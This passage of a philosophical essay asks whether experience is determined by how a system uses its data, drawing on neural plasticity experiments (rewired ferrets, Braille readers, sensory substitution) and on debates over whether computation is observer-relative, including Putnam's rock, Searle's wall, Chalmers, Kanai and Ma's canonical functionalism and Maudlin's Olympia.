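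The premise also affects which theory of content to choose. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs when they see something red. They enjoy the sensation, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the rising sun or red flowers. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads.

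On Millikan's theory, B represents that there are fewer snorf in that direction, because this is what made climbing the hill useful. Millikan accepts this result, but Pietroski finds it absurd, since a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. If we add representationalism, the absence of snorf, not red, determines what B is like for a kimu. Anyone who thinks that kimu have a sensation of red must therefore give up either representationalism or Millikan's account of B. Neander's theory avoids the problem because it takes B to represent red, which B has the function of responding to.

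The question about the growers' sorter also applies to us. Our ancestors may have benefited from seeing red largely because it helped them find ripe fruit, but fire engines look red to us as well as ripe tomatoes. A representationalist who wants content to match experience therefore has reason to prefer a theory that considers what produces the data, or all the tasks the data serve, over one that considers only a single benefit.

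Even then, the content may be less definite than the experience seems to be. If a frog's use of its data doesn't settle whether the data represents food or a small dark moving thing, a representationalist who thinks that frogs are conscious has to say that what the frog's experience is like is indefinite in the same way. Representationalism also implies that if content depends on history, experience does too. Dretske accepted this, even though it means that two creatures with identical brains could differ in whether they experience anything.

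## Experiments on whether use shapes what is experienced

Suppose the growers disconnect the colour sensor from the fruit-sorting machine and connect a scale instead, so that the register R holds 1 whenever a fruit is heavy. The left gate still leads to the market for ripe fruit, so heavy green apples end up there. A year later the growers start selling by weight and use the left gate for heavy fruit. If use fixes what data represent, a 1 in R still means "ripe" after the sensor is replaced, although it is often wrong, and it means "heavy" only once the growers sell by weight.

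The strong thesis makes a similar prediction about experience. If an area of the brain starts to receive signals from a new source, the experience that goes with its activity should stay the same until the rest of the brain uses that activity differently, and should then change. In *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*, the philosophers Hurley and Noë find examples of two outcomes. In cortical dominance, activity in an area of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, comes with the same kind of experience as before, despite the new source. In cortical deference, the experience changes to match the new source.

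### Ferrets with rewired brains

Nerve fibres from a ferret's eyes normally lead to the visual part of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and signals then travel to visual cortex. Researchers in Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT operated on newborn ferrets so that these fibres grew into the auditory part of the thalamus instead, and light then produced activity in auditory cortex.

In 2000 Sur, Sarah Pallas and Laurie von Melchner published a test of what such animals do with this activity. They took ferrets with only one rewired hemisphere and trained them to respond one way to lights and another way to sounds, presenting both to the normal hemisphere. The researchers then showed a light in the part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway covers, and the ferrets responded as they had learned to respond to lights. They still did so after the researchers destroyed the visual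 part of the thalamus on that side, but they lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

The Pallas lab takes this to mean that the ferrets perceived light with their auditory cortex, and that a region of cortex can switch from one sense to another. The lab later found that rewiring made the cortex worse at handling its remaining auditory signals.

A ferret cannot report whether the flash looked like a light or sounded like a noise. Its choice is some evidence that the flash looked like a light, because we would expect an animal that heard a noise to give the response for sounds. But these ferrets had grown up with the pathway, so they could have learned to treat its signals as signs of a light however the signals felt. Ned Block raised this kind of doubt with Hurley and Noë, suggesting that the area may have acquired a new function without a new experience.

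The surgery also changed the wiring of auditory cortex, not only its use. In normal visual cortex, neighbouring neurons tend to respond most strongly to lines at the same angle. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur found similar groups of neurons in the rewired auditory cortex, and the sideways connections within the area also came to resemble those of visual cortex. So even if the ferrets' experience changed, someone who identifies experience with a type of neural wiring can attribute the change to the new wiring.

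### Phantom arms and coloured words

Some people who have lost an arm feel a touch on the face both there and on the missing arm. The areas of cortex for the face and the arm are next to each other, and signals from the face now seem to reach the arm's area. Activity there still feels like a touch on the arm, so this is a case of dominance.

Synaesthesia may be another. Some people see colours when they read or hear particular words or numbers. In one test, people looked at a display of 2s and 5s drawn as mirror images, with the 5s arranged in a pattern. Most people could not see the pattern, but it stood out for those who saw the two numerals in different colours. Scans of people who see colours when they hear words show activity in a part of visual cortex involved in seeing colour. Hurley and Noë are cautious about this case because nobody has established that synaesthesia involves unusual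 nerve connections. If it does, activity in that area is still accompanied by an experience of colour after a lifetime of responding to words.

Both cases may be compatible with the claim that use shapes experience, although they seem to count against it. The cause of the activity has changed, but the rest of the brain may still use the activity in the same way. People with synaesthesia use their colours to find the 5s, just as anyone would use printed colours. Synaesthesia is therefore a problem for a theory on which a state's regular cause determines what the state is like, but not for a theory on which the processes that use the state determine this.

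The phantom arm is harder to explain. In the first weeks, the brain may still interpret the activity as it always has. But if the feeling lasts for years, the person has had plenty of opportunity to learn that the touches are on the face. The feeling may not stay the same, though, since there is evidence that these sensations change a good deal over time.

### Touch from visual cortex

Human subjects can say what they feel. People who have been blind from an early age show activity in visual cortex when they read Braille, and researchers can interfere with that activity using transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held near the head sends magnetic pulses into the brain. In one experiment that Hurley and Noë rely on, pulses to visual cortex caused early-blind readers to make mistakes and to report that dots were missing, extra or nonsensical. In sighted people, such pulses disturb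 vision but not touch.

Kupers, Pappens and Maertens de Noordhout (2007), in *rTMS of the occipital cortex abolishes Braille reading and repetition priming*, found that repeated magnetic pulses over visual cortex increased blind readers' errors in Braille, whereas pulses over the area for touch did not. If visual cortex had merely begun to help with touch, it would be odd for it to matter more than the touch area. Pulses to visual cortex also impair blind people's processing of word meanings, so the errors may have more to do with language than with feeling the dots. The result therefore shows that the pulses disrupted some part of Braille reading, but not that activity in visual cortex feels like touch.

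Kupers, Fumal and colleagues (2006), in *Transcranial magnetic stimulation of the visual cortex induces somatotopically organized qualia*, tested this more directly in blind people who had trained with a tongue display, a device that turns a picture into a pattern of weak electrical stimulation on the tongue. When the researchers stimulated the participants' visual cortex, some felt something on the tongue, although nothing was touching it, and where they felt it depended on which part of the cortex the pulse targeted. Blindfolded sighted people who had trained with the same device did the task equally well, but stimulating their visual cortex produced no such sensation in any of them. The researchers concluded that what activity in a cortical area feels like reflects the area's new source of input.

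Pulses to the visual cortex make some blind Braille readers feel sensations in their fingers. The number of places on the cortex that produce the feeling appears to increase with how many hours a day they read, as we would expect if use shapes experience.

Another explanation is possible because the effects of stimulation can spread along nerve connections to other parts of the brain. In people blind from an early age, a pulse to visual cortex might travel to the area that has always handled touch on the tongue or the fingers, and the feeling might arise there. This would be a case of dominance after all, and blindness and practice would only have strengthened the connection between the two areas. To exclude this, researchers would have to show that the sensation survives when they block activity in the touch area.

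Another training study, *Recruitment of Occipital Cortex during Sensory Substitution Training Linked to Subjective Experience*, suggests the opposite. In it, 18 blind and 10 blindfolded sighted people trained for three months to identify shapes with a tactile device. Seven of the blind participants said, without prompting, that they saw flashes of light that matched the touches. Scalp electrodes picked up a response from visual cortex in those seven, but not in the other blind participants, who had done the same training. None of the sighted participants reported anything like seeing.

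So one group felt activity in visual cortex as touch, while the other saw it as light when touch produced it. Earlier experience of seeing might explain some of the difference. One person who suddenly went blind saw flashes when they heard sounds, and a visual cortex that has processed sight for years may keep that role for some time. But the amount of training alone cannot explain why seven people saw flashes and eleven did not.

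### Seeing with the skin

Paul Bach-y-Rita studied sensory substitution without altering the nerves. He fitted blind people with a camera, worn on the head or shoulder, that controlled a set of vibrators or electrodes on the back or thigh. At first they felt only patterns on the skin. After some practice, in some cases a few minutes, they began to describe objects out in front of them, some partly hidden behind others. This happened only when they moved the camera themselves, and they continued to feel patterns on the skin if it stayed still or somebody else moved it.

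This is a better test of the strong thesis than the ferret experiments. The signals still travel from the skin to the cortical area for touch, and a few minutes is too short for much rewiring. The changes are in how the signals vary as the person moves and in what the person can do with them.

It is harder to say whether the new experience is visual. Hurley and Noë argue that it is at least like vision, because objects seem to grow as the person approaches and to disappear behind other objects, and neither happens in touch. The participants may still notice the sensations on their backs if they attend to them. A sceptic could compare them with a blind person who feels the kerb at the tip of a cane, and so perceives something at a distance by touch. Nobody thinks that the kerb looks like anything to that person. If the comparison is right, use has changed what the participants' experience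 is about, but the experience is still tactile.

Hurley and Noë use these experiments to explain why deference occurs in some cases and dominance in others. They ask why activity in a brain area goes with seeing rather than hearing, or with red rather than green, and set aside why there is any experience at all. They argue that each sense has its own pattern of sensorimotor contingencies, meaning the ways in which sensory signals change when a person moves. When someone walks towards a bell, its image grows and its sound gets louder. If they blink, the image vanishes for a moment but the sound does not change. On this account, seeing is exploring the world with a practical grasp of the visual pattern. They hold that an area's activity comes to feel different when its signals enter a new pattern and the person learns to use that pattern.

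Experiments with reversing goggles test this within a single sense. The goggles swap left and right, so the wearer's right hand looks as if it is on the left. James Taylor described a wearer who moved about in them over a long period and followed a strict training programme. Things eventually looked as if they were on the correct side again, but the change was piecemeal and depended on what he had practised. After a lot of cycling, he saw buildings on the correct side, but the writing on their signs still looked reversed until he practised reading.

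The goggles also count against a simpler rule, that experience changes when the new input comes from another sense and stays the same when it comes from the same sense. Synaesthesia would be an exception in the other direction. Another simple rule is that early changes lead to deference and late ones to dominance. There is little evidence on this. People who lost their sight at about 14 or later did not show activity in visual cortex when they read Braille, so there was no new input to test. Even if one of these rules held, Hurley and Noë would still want to know why.

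Their own account predicts that people who do not control the camera will go on feeling only touch, a prediction that could have turned out false. But the account has trouble with a case they mention themselves. Some people born without arms have phantom arms, although they could never learn how touch on an arm changes as the arm moves. If they feel touches on those arms, they do so without the practice the account seems to require.

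Another difference from the strong thesis is that Hurley and Noë look for the explanation in the relations between brain, body and surroundings, whereas the strong thesis identifies the experience with data inside the system. Deference does not settle which view is right, because an area of cortex can stay in the same place while its activity changes in other ways. An experience may therefore still depend entirely on the brain even when its character follows the new input.

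### Whether the brain area has a new job

All of this assumes that areas of cortex can change what they do. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, argue that they do not. They count a change as reorganisation only if an area receives a new input, performs a computation it does not perform in a normal animal, and contributes to behaviour by doing so. They think that in the supposed examples, learning or injury has only strengthened connections and abilities that were there from the start.

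Each of a mouse's whiskers has its own small patch of cortex, but some neurons in a patch also respond to neighbouring whiskers. When a stroke destroyed the patch for one whisker, no additional neurons nearby began to respond to it. Neurons that already responded to it did so more strongly, but only after the researchers plucked the other whiskers so that the mouse had to rely on that one.

The ferrets come closest to meeting the definition. Makin and Krakauer accept that the auditory cortex received a new input and drove visual behaviour. But they object that the animals only had to detect a light, and that an area built for hearing might detect any kind of signal without learning a new computation. This slightly understates the result, because the ferrets could also use the rewired pathway to tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than with normal vision. But nobody showed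 that the ferrets used the area's new sensitivity to the angle of a line.

Makin and Krakauer's argument about blind people relies on areas beyond the first stage of visual cortex. One area that responds to the sight of body parts also responds when people feel a model of a hand, whether they are blind or sighted. Another area distinguishes categories of object by sight, and in blind people it distinguishes them by sound in a similar way. Even in sighted people, it contains some information about the sounds. Makin and Krakauer conclude that in blind people these areas have kept their function and get more of their input from another sense.

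Experiments on deaf cats are consistent with this. In one, researchers compared three deaf cats with three hearing cats and found that the deaf cats were better at locating things at the edge of their vision and at detecting motion. Cooling the part of auditory cortex that normally locates sounds, which temporarily shuts it down, removed the deaf cats' advantage in locating things. Cooling a different part removed their advantage in detecting motion. The cooling did not impair the hearing cats' vision. Cooling the first stage of auditory cortex seems to make no difference to vision. It seems that an area that normally locates sounds can also locate things by sight.

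If Makin and Krakauer are right, the experiments on blind people are too narrow to test the strong thesis. A brain area could do the same job with input from the skin as with input from the eyes, yet its activity could be experienced as touch in one case and as sight in the other. This would refute the view that an area's own computation determines what its activity is like. Functionalists who count the activity's wider role, including its causes and effects, can answer that this role has changed. Representationalists have the more specific problem of explaining why feeling a hand and seeing one are very different experiences when both can represent the same shape. They have to find a difference elsewhere in the content, for instance that sight represents colour and touch represents pressure.

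Supporters of reorganisation can cite the case of a blind woman, an expert Braille reader, who completely lost the ability to read Braille after a stroke damaged her visual cortex on both sides. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* calls this perhaps the most striking evidence that visual cortex does useful work in blind people. Her dependence on the area goes far beyond the faint response to touch found in sighted people. Makin and Krakauer could reply that the stroke damaged her processing of language, but visual cortex would still have had a role in her that it is not known to have in sighted people. The dispute is partly about how much an ability has to grow before it counts as new, though Makin and Krakauer deny that they are arguing about words.

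They also describe children, some as old as 12, who had dense cataracts from birth. When surgeons removed the cataracts, the children could see some things at once, and they were subject to the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer. Their visual cortex had evidently kept its original role. This is also a problem for Hurley and Noë, because the children had had no chance to practise. A little light may have reached their eyes before surgery, but in fish, working visual circuits develop without any activity to guide them. If the brain has some ways of using its data before any learning, use could still determine experience, but natural selection would have set up much of that use.

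### Information that nothing uses

Activity in a brain area does not show that the rest of the brain uses that activity. *In a Case of Longstanding Low Vision Regions of Visual Cortex* (Silson, Gouws and colleagues, 2022) reports on S, a visually impaired adult who can read very large print by sight and Braille by touch. Parts of S's visual cortex respond to Braille characters under the finger. The researchers applied repeated magnetic pulses to those parts to test whether S needed them to tell the characters apart, and concluded that S did not.

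Makin and Krakauer give a similar warning about decoding, in which a computer program learns to work out from brain activity what a person is seeing, hearing or touching. The program may find a difference between two patterns of activity that the brain does not use.

Artificial neural networks, which are programs that pass numbers through layers of simple units, are convenient for studying this problem because researchers can read or change any of the numbers. Experiments on them can test theories of content without assuming that the networks have experiences, but without that assumption they cannot show that content determines experience.

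Suppose researchers train a network to judge from photographs whether fruit is ripe. They then train a small second program, called a probe, that can detect from the numbers in a middle layer whether the fruit was on a wooden table. The layer therefore carries information about the table, but the network may not use it. To test this, the researchers replace the part of the layer's activity that the probe relies on with what it would have been for fruit on a metal tray, then run the later layers. If the network's judgements of ripeness stay the same, that is evidence that it was not using the information. On a theory that ties content to use, we would then have no reason to say that the layer represents the table.

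Such interventions can mislead. The altered numbers may form a combination that no photograph would produce, so a changed judgement could be a response to the unusual combination rather than to the tray. If the judgement doesn't change, the network may be using a second copy of the information.

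## Whether it is a fact which computation a physical system performs

Researchers who replace the numbers in a network's middle layer take for granted that the hardware holds numbers. Physically it holds electric charges, and engineers decided which charges count as which numbers. If every computation depends on somebody's interpretation in this way, the strong thesis faces a short argument:

1. Which computation a system performs depends on how an observer interprets it.
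2. Which experience a person has does not depend on how an observer interprets them.
3. So, by Leibniz's law, experiences are not computations.

The dispute is about the first premise.

### One gate, two functions

Bishop and Nasuto support the premise with an example from a 2013 paper by Spencer and colleagues. A logic gate has two inputs and one output, and it outputs 5 volts only when both inputs are 5 volts.

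| Input voltages | Output voltage | If 5 volts means "true" | If 0 volts means "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0 and 5 | 0 | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 5 and 0 | 0 | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 5 and 5 | 5 | true, true → true | false, false → false |

Suppose a logic gate outputs 5 volts when both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", the gate computes AND. If 0 volts means "true", the output is true when at least one input is true, so the same gate computes OR. Bishop and Nasuto accept that fewer functions fit a system as it becomes more complex, but they think what it computes still depends on the choice of labels.

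A defender of the strong thesis can treat AND and OR here as two names for one pattern, in which the output takes one state when both inputs are in that state, and the other state otherwise. If an experience is a pattern of this kind, swapping the labels "true" and "false" does not change it.

This reply does not cover every case. Suppose a gate's wires can carry a low, medium or high voltage. The output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and medium otherwise. The gate computes AND if we count medium as 0 along with low, and OR if we count medium as 1 along with high. Changing the labels cannot turn one grouping into the other, because a high input and a medium input have different values on the first grouping and the same value on the second.

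Shagrir points out that even on strict definitions of implementation, very simple devices implement quite different automata at the same time. In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, he argues that such cases undermine the claim that implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind. If a brain implemented two automata at once, and each was enough for a mind, the brain would seem to have two minds.

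### Rocks and walls

Putnam, who had done so much to establish functionalism, later gave a much more sweeping argument against it. Suppose that a rock warms up in the sun and passes through four physical states, s1, s2, s3 and s4. We want it to implement a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. We define A as "s1 or s3" and B as "s2 or s4":

*s1 → s2 → s3 → s4*

*A → B → A → B*

Under this mapping, the rock goes through exactly the states that the machine should. A more complicated sequence needs only a different grouping of rock states, and perhaps more of them. Rocks have plenty of states, because heat, light and gravity from outside keep changing them slightly. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton (a machine with a finite number of states).

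If the machine has inputs and outputs, the mapping also has to respect those, so a rock does not implement it. But any system that produces the right outputs for its inputs does, whatever happens inside it. Putnam concluded that functionalism, "if it were correct, would imply behaviourism".

Bishop turned this result into an argument he calls "Dancing with Pixies". If performing the right computation is enough for experience, and every rock performs every computation over some period, then every rock has every experience that some computation is enough for. Bishop considers this absurd and concludes that computation is not enough for experience.

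Searle reached a similar conclusion without a proof. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he claims that the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of moving molecules in the wall has the same structure as the program. By the same reasoning, a big enough wall would be running any program a brain runs.

Searle thinks functionalists overlook this because they compare computers with things like carburettors, which can be made of brass or steel. But a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, which limits what it can be made of. A computer, he argues, only needs states to which someone can assign 0s and 1s, and anything has such states.

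Searle distinguishes two problems. The first is that everything counts as a computer, which he concedes a tighter definition of computation would probably avoid. The second, which he considers deeper, is that being a 0 or a 1, unlike having a certain mass, is not a physical property. If he is right, even a desktop computer computes only relative to someone who treats its states as symbols, so a definition that excluded walls would not solve the second problem. Most replies to Putnam and Searle first address the problem of rocks and walls, so they need a further argument to answer the second.

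### What would have happened otherwise

The rock's mapping covers only what actually happened. Suppose the alternating machine has a button that makes it stay in its current state for one step. If someone presses the button while the machine is in B, it stays in B. Nothing about the rock corresponds to this. If someone knocks the rock while it is in s2, it goes into some new state that the mapping does not include.

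In *On implementing a computation* (1994), Chalmers argues that a physical system implements a computation if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. The system must be such that if it were in a given state and received a given input, it would go into the right next state, even for states and inputs that never occur. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), he argues that Putnam's proof fails, but agrees that it exposed the need for a theory of implementation.

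The requirement that a system would have gone through the right states from any starting state can still be too easy to meet when the machine it is supposed to implement has no inputs. Suppose a clock sits next to a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting can stand for a state in which the machine could start, and each combination of a setting and a time can stand for the state the machine would have reached by then. The clock and dial would then go through the right sequence from any setting, but they do nothing that anyone would ordinarily call computing.

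Chalmers therefore uses combinatorial-state automata, whose total state is a list of the states of their parts. The fruit-sorting machine's state might be the list (register, gate). The rules determine each part's next state from the present states of the parts and the inputs, and each item on the list has to correspond to a separate physical part. The clock and dial do not have enough parts that affect one another. An automaton with a hundred two-state parts has 2¹⁰⁰ total states, about 10³⁰. A physical system implements it only if it is disposed to make the right transition from every one of them, so a rock would implement it only by an extraordinary coincidence.

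The philosopher Curtis Brown argues that this does not fully solve the problem, since finite combinatorial automata without inputs have trivial implementations much like the ones Chalmers introduced them to avoid. He also finds them too powerful, because their rules can perform any computation in a single step. A rule could, for example, sort a list of numbers at once, without the comparisons a sorting program makes. Leaving out these steps would be a serious omission for someone who identifies an experience with a process.

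The gate with three voltages is also a problem for Chalmers's theory. Under either grouping of the voltages, the gate would give the correct output for every combination of inputs, so the requirement does not determine whether the gate computes AND or OR.

### Mechanisms that treat voltages alike

Piccinini holds that a computing system is a mechanism with the function of manipulating certain physical states according to rules (as summarised in Ma and Kanai, 2026, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*). The rules concern only differences between the states, so the same rules can govern voltages or water levels. On this account, rocks and walls do not compute, because they have no parts with this function.

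The mechanism also determines which physical states count as the same digit. The voltage in the sorter's register R is never exactly three volts, but the gate mechanism responds the same way to 2.9 volts as to 3.1. We choose to call both voltages "1", but they would have the same effect whatever we called them.

To tell what the gate with three voltages computes, we would have to look at what its output is connected to. If the next component responds to a medium voltage as it does to a low one, the gate computes AND in that circuit. If the next component responds to medium as it does to high, the gate computes OR. So the way a system uses its data can help to determine what it computes, as well as what the data represent. But if the output goes to two components that respond differently, the gate computes both AND and OR.

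Shagrir would settle such cases by content, because he thinks that what a system's states represent is essential to determining which computation it performs. He also thinks that calling something a computer is partly a matter of perspective. If use determines content, and content determines which computation the system performs, then the use cannot already be a computation. Someone who holds the strong thesis and accepts Shagrir's proposal therefore has to describe use in causal terms, such as which voltages open which gate.

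### States with the same future

A third reply tries to derive the computational states from the system's behaviour, without anyone having to group them. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Canonical Functionalism*, start with a set of possible inputs and a set of possible outputs. For a state *x* and a finite sequence of inputs *w*, let *B(x, w)* be the output that the system would give if it started in *x* and received *w*. Two states are then the same functional state if no sequence of inputs could ever tell them apart:

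*x ∼ y if and only if B(x, w) = B(y, w) for every finite input sequence w*

The sequences include the empty one, so equivalent states must also have the same current output. Merging all equivalent states that the system can reach gives what Kanai and Ma call its canonical functional structure.

Suppose that the growers add a lamp to the sorter that is on when an odd number of red fruits has gone past. The circuit that controls it has three states:

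| State | Lamp | Next state after a green fruit | Next state after a red fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Off | Y | Z |
| Y | Off | X | Z |
| Z | On | Z | X |

The lamp is off in both X and Y. A red fruit takes both of them to Z, and after that there is no difference left to detect. A green fruit only exchanges them, so we are again comparing X with Y. However many fruits follow, the lamp will therefore do the same thing whether the circuit started in X or in Y. We can merge these two states into one, E:

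| State | Lamp | Next state after a green fruit | Next state after a red fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Off | E | Z |
| Z | On | Z | E |

The lamp depends only on the distinction between odd and even, which the two remaining states preserve. X and Y differed only because of how someone happened to build the circuit.

That X and Y stand for the same thing follows from what the circuit would do, not from anyone's decision. Kanai and Ma prove that any two systems with the same complete input-output behaviour have the same canonical structure, apart from the names of the states. The mathematics is close to a standard method for finding the smallest machine that does a given job. They propose that a functionalist theory of consciousness should be about this structure, but they do not claim that functionalism is true or say which structures are conscious.

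Someone still has to specify what counts as an input or an output. If the growers added a second lamp that was on only in state X, then X and Y would no longer be equivalent. Kanai and Ma accept that different choices can give different structures, but think that a theory of consciousness has to justify its choice.

### Lookup tables and unfolded networks

The canonical structure depends only on how a system would respond to inputs, so any two systems that would always respond in the same way have the same canonical structure. For example, a device could control the lamp by looking up each possible sequence of fruit in a table. The table would need 2²¹ − 1 (2,097,151) entries to cover sequences of up to twenty fruits, whereas the circuit needs only two states. If the table covered every sequence the circuit could ever receive, the device would have the same canonical structure as the circuit.

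A similar table could in principle store everything that a conscious person would say and do in response to every possible series of sights and sounds. Most people doubt that looking up entries in such a table would produce any experience. Kanai and Ma argue that anyone who thinks consciousness depends only on canonical structure has to accept that the table is conscious, and that anyone who denies this has to say what else consciousness requires. They do not claim that the table is conscious. By contrast, a table that paired each response with only the present input would take no account of earlier inputs, so its responses would soon differ noticeably from a person's.

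Chandaria and colleagues use the term "shallow functionalism" for the view that mental states depend only on a system's observable behaviour. Kanai and Ma initially distinguished their view from behaviourism because it concerns everything a system *would* do, rather than what it happens to do. But their theorem shows that a system's complete input-output behaviour fully determines its canonical structure. In a later paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), Kanai and Ma agree that the original definition resembles a behavioural criterion and probably misses differences that matter.

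The same issue arises for neural networks. In a recurrent network, activity can travel in loops, so a unit can affect others that later affect it, while in a feedforward network activity only moves forward. The lamp's circuit is recurrent because it overwrites a single stored value each time a fruit passes. An engineer could unfold it for twenty fruits by building a chain of twenty units, each of which is used once and combines the previous unit's result with the colour of one fruit. The lamp would behave the same way for any sequence of up to twenty fruits.

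Adrien Doerig and colleagues used this in 2019 to argue against theories on which consciousness requires recurrence. Scientists test theories of consciousness against what people report and do. For any recurrent network, there is an unfolded one that would produce the same reports, so no report could show that only the recurrent network was conscious. Doerig and colleagues concluded that such theories are either false or impossible to test.

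Their main target was integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond their separate effects. In a feedforward network, effects never return to the part that caused them, so on this theory the network has no experience, however cleverly it behaves. *A Non-equilibrium Thermodynamic Framework of Consciousness* (2020) notes that a functionalist would treat the two networks alike if they implement the same function. In 2024 Findlay and colleagues applied the theory to ordinary computers and argued that a computer could reproduce everything another system does without having that system's experience.

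Supporters of integrated information theory can accept that reports would not distinguish the two networks. The theory starts from features of experience that people know from their own case, and its supporters think they can extend it to systems whose reports can't be trusted. They can add that reports are no evidence for the functionalist's conclusion either.

### Looking inside the mechanism

Kanai and Ma's repair is to count what happens inside a system as well as its outputs. Let *T(x, a, w, J)* be the series of readings we would get from a set of parts *J* if the system started in *x*, received the inputs *w* and underwent an intervention *a*, such as someone holding a part in a fixed state. Two states are now the same only if they would give the same readings in every case:

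*x ≈ y if and only if T(x, a, w, J) = T(y, a, w, J) for every admissible a, w and J*

They illustrate this with a machine that has two registers, *x* and *y*, each holding 0 or 1. At each step it receives an input *u*, copies the old value of *y* into *x*, and sets *y* to 1 if the old *x* and *u* differ and to 0 otherwise. Its output is *x*. An unfolded version has a separate unit for each register at each step (*x₀*, *y₀*, *x₁*, *y₁* and so on). Given the same inputs, both versions produce the same outputs.

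Suppose that both registers start at 0 and every input is 1. We then interfere with *y* from step 1:

| Case | Outputs at steps 0 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Either machine, left alone | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Recurrent machine, with register *y* held at 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Unfolded machine, with unit *y₁* set to 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |

In the recurrent machine, intervening once on *y* changes everything that follows, because the machine keeps reusing *y*. The unfolded machine has no single part that does what *y* does, so someone would have to set *y₁*, *y₂*, *y₃* and *y₄* to 0 separately to get the same result. A lookup table has no such part either, unless its stored entries are physically organised so that they change one another as *x* and *y* do, in which case Kanai and Ma say it is no longer a mere table.

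So the two networks can perform different computations even though they behave identically, and a functionalist can consistently say that only one of them is conscious. The repair does not show that only one is, and Kanai and Ma leave open whether a lasting part like *y* matters to experience.

It also brings back the problem of which differences to ignore. Anyone who can look inside the lamp's circuit can tell X from Y, so those states no longer count as the same. If every detectable difference counted, no silicon chip would share a computational state with a brain, since an instrument could always tell a transistor from a neuron. Kanai and Ma avoid this by counting only "admissible" interventions and readings, those that belong to the system's own physical organisation at the relevant level of detail. They also suggest that an approximate match is enough if small changes in organisation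 make only small changes in experience. But they describe choosing the level of detail as an unsolved problem, and the strong thesis needs a solution, because without one we do not know which computational state an experience is supposed to be.

According to integrated information theory's "exclusion" postulate, a system is conscious at only one level of detail, the one at which its parts are most integrated. Kanai and Ma do not assume this, and think a computer simulating a brain might have an experience at the level of the simulation, whatever is true of its transistors. They also question why the theory's supporters should treat individual transistors as a computer's units, when some combination of transistors might capture its organisation better.

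### Machinery that never moves

Every reply so far relies on what a system would have done if things had gone differently. In 1989 the philosopher Tim Maudlin described a machine called Olympia to show how strange this reliance is.

The thought experiment begins with a machine made of water tanks that performs a computation supposed to be an experience. We run it on one input and record the order in which the tanks fill and empty. We then rearrange the tanks in a row so that a single moving arm fills and empties them in that order. The arm makes the same motions whatever the tanks contain, so this new machine, called Olympia, would do the wrong thing for any other input. By Chalmers's standard, Olympia therefore does not perform the computation.

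We attach a copy of the original machine to each tank, with a trigger that starts the copy if the tank is in an unexpected state. With these backups, Olympia would respond correctly to every input, so it seems to meet the standard. Because we run it only on the original input, none of the backups moves. If we then jam the triggers, Olympia no longer performs the computation, although the arm and the tanks move exactly as before.

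If the experience is the computation, Olympia has it when the triggers are free and lacks it when they are jammed. Maudlin found this incredible. He thought that what a system experiences during some period depends on its physical activity during that period, so it should not matter to the experience whether a machine that never moves would have moved.

One answer is that the two versions of Olympia differ physically even while the backups are idle. An unblown fuse differs from a nail put in its place, even when the same current flows through both. On this view, experience depends on dispositions as well as activity. This removes the contradiction, but it still makes an experience depend on parts that have no effect on what happens.

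Kanai and Ma instead require that the parts responsible for what the system would have done in other circumstances also play a part in what it actually does. Their two-register machine reads and overwrites *y* at every step, so *y* meets this condition. Olympia's backups do not, since removing them would leave the run unchanged. So on Kanai and Ma's view, the backups never gave Olympia the right organisation, and jamming the triggers makes no difference to whether it has an experience.

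This seems right about Olympia, but it is harder to apply to a brain. When someone looks at a tomato, many neurons that would respond to a lime stay silent. Kanai and Ma can say that a silent neuron still contributes, just as a 0 in the sorter's register opens the right gate. But if removing a silent neuron would leave the rest of the brain's activity unchanged while the person looked at the tomato, it is in the same position as Olympia's backups. If such neurons do not count, the experience of red does not depend on most of what the visual system could have done.

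Dropping the requirement altogether brings back the problem of the rock. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that over a limited period every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run, meaning the series of states the automaton actually goes through. This claim is more modest than Putnam's. But if only actual activity mattered, going through the right series of states would be enough for an experience, and the rock would have the experience too. The computationalist has to require more than a rock provides without making experience depend on Olympia's backups.

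### Labels, boundaries and level of detail

The 2026 papers return to Searle's deeper problem, that a computation might depend on an observer even if computation is defined strictly enough to exclude rocks. Alexander Lerchner uses "abstraction fallacy" to mean mistaking a computational description of a physical process for the process itself. In his view, symbols exist only once a "mapmaker", a living agent with experiences, divides continuous physical change into a fixed set of them. Depending on how the mapmaker does this, the same series of voltages can be Beethoven's Fifth, the same music backwards and inverted, or a list of stock prices. Lerchner concludes that computation requires consciousness and therefore cannot be what consciousness is.

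Ma and Kanai agree that symbols of this kind depend on an observer, but they object that Lerchner's argument conflates three things people do when they identify a computation.

One is to choose labels, such as calling R's high voltage "1" or "red". These are arbitrary.

Another is to choose what Ma and Kanai call a partition. For the sorter, this means deciding which parts belong to the system (the sensor, register and gate mechanism, but not the conveyor belt), which voltages count as one state, and which changes count as interventions. Ma and Kanai admit that a theorist has to make these choices, but deny that the choices are arbitrary, because they can be wrong. Suppose an engineer counts every voltage below 2 as the low state, but the gate mechanism changes its response at 1.5. If someone sets R to 1.7 volts, the engineer will expect the right gate to open, but the left one will open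 instead. No such experiment could show that "1" is the wrong name for the high state.

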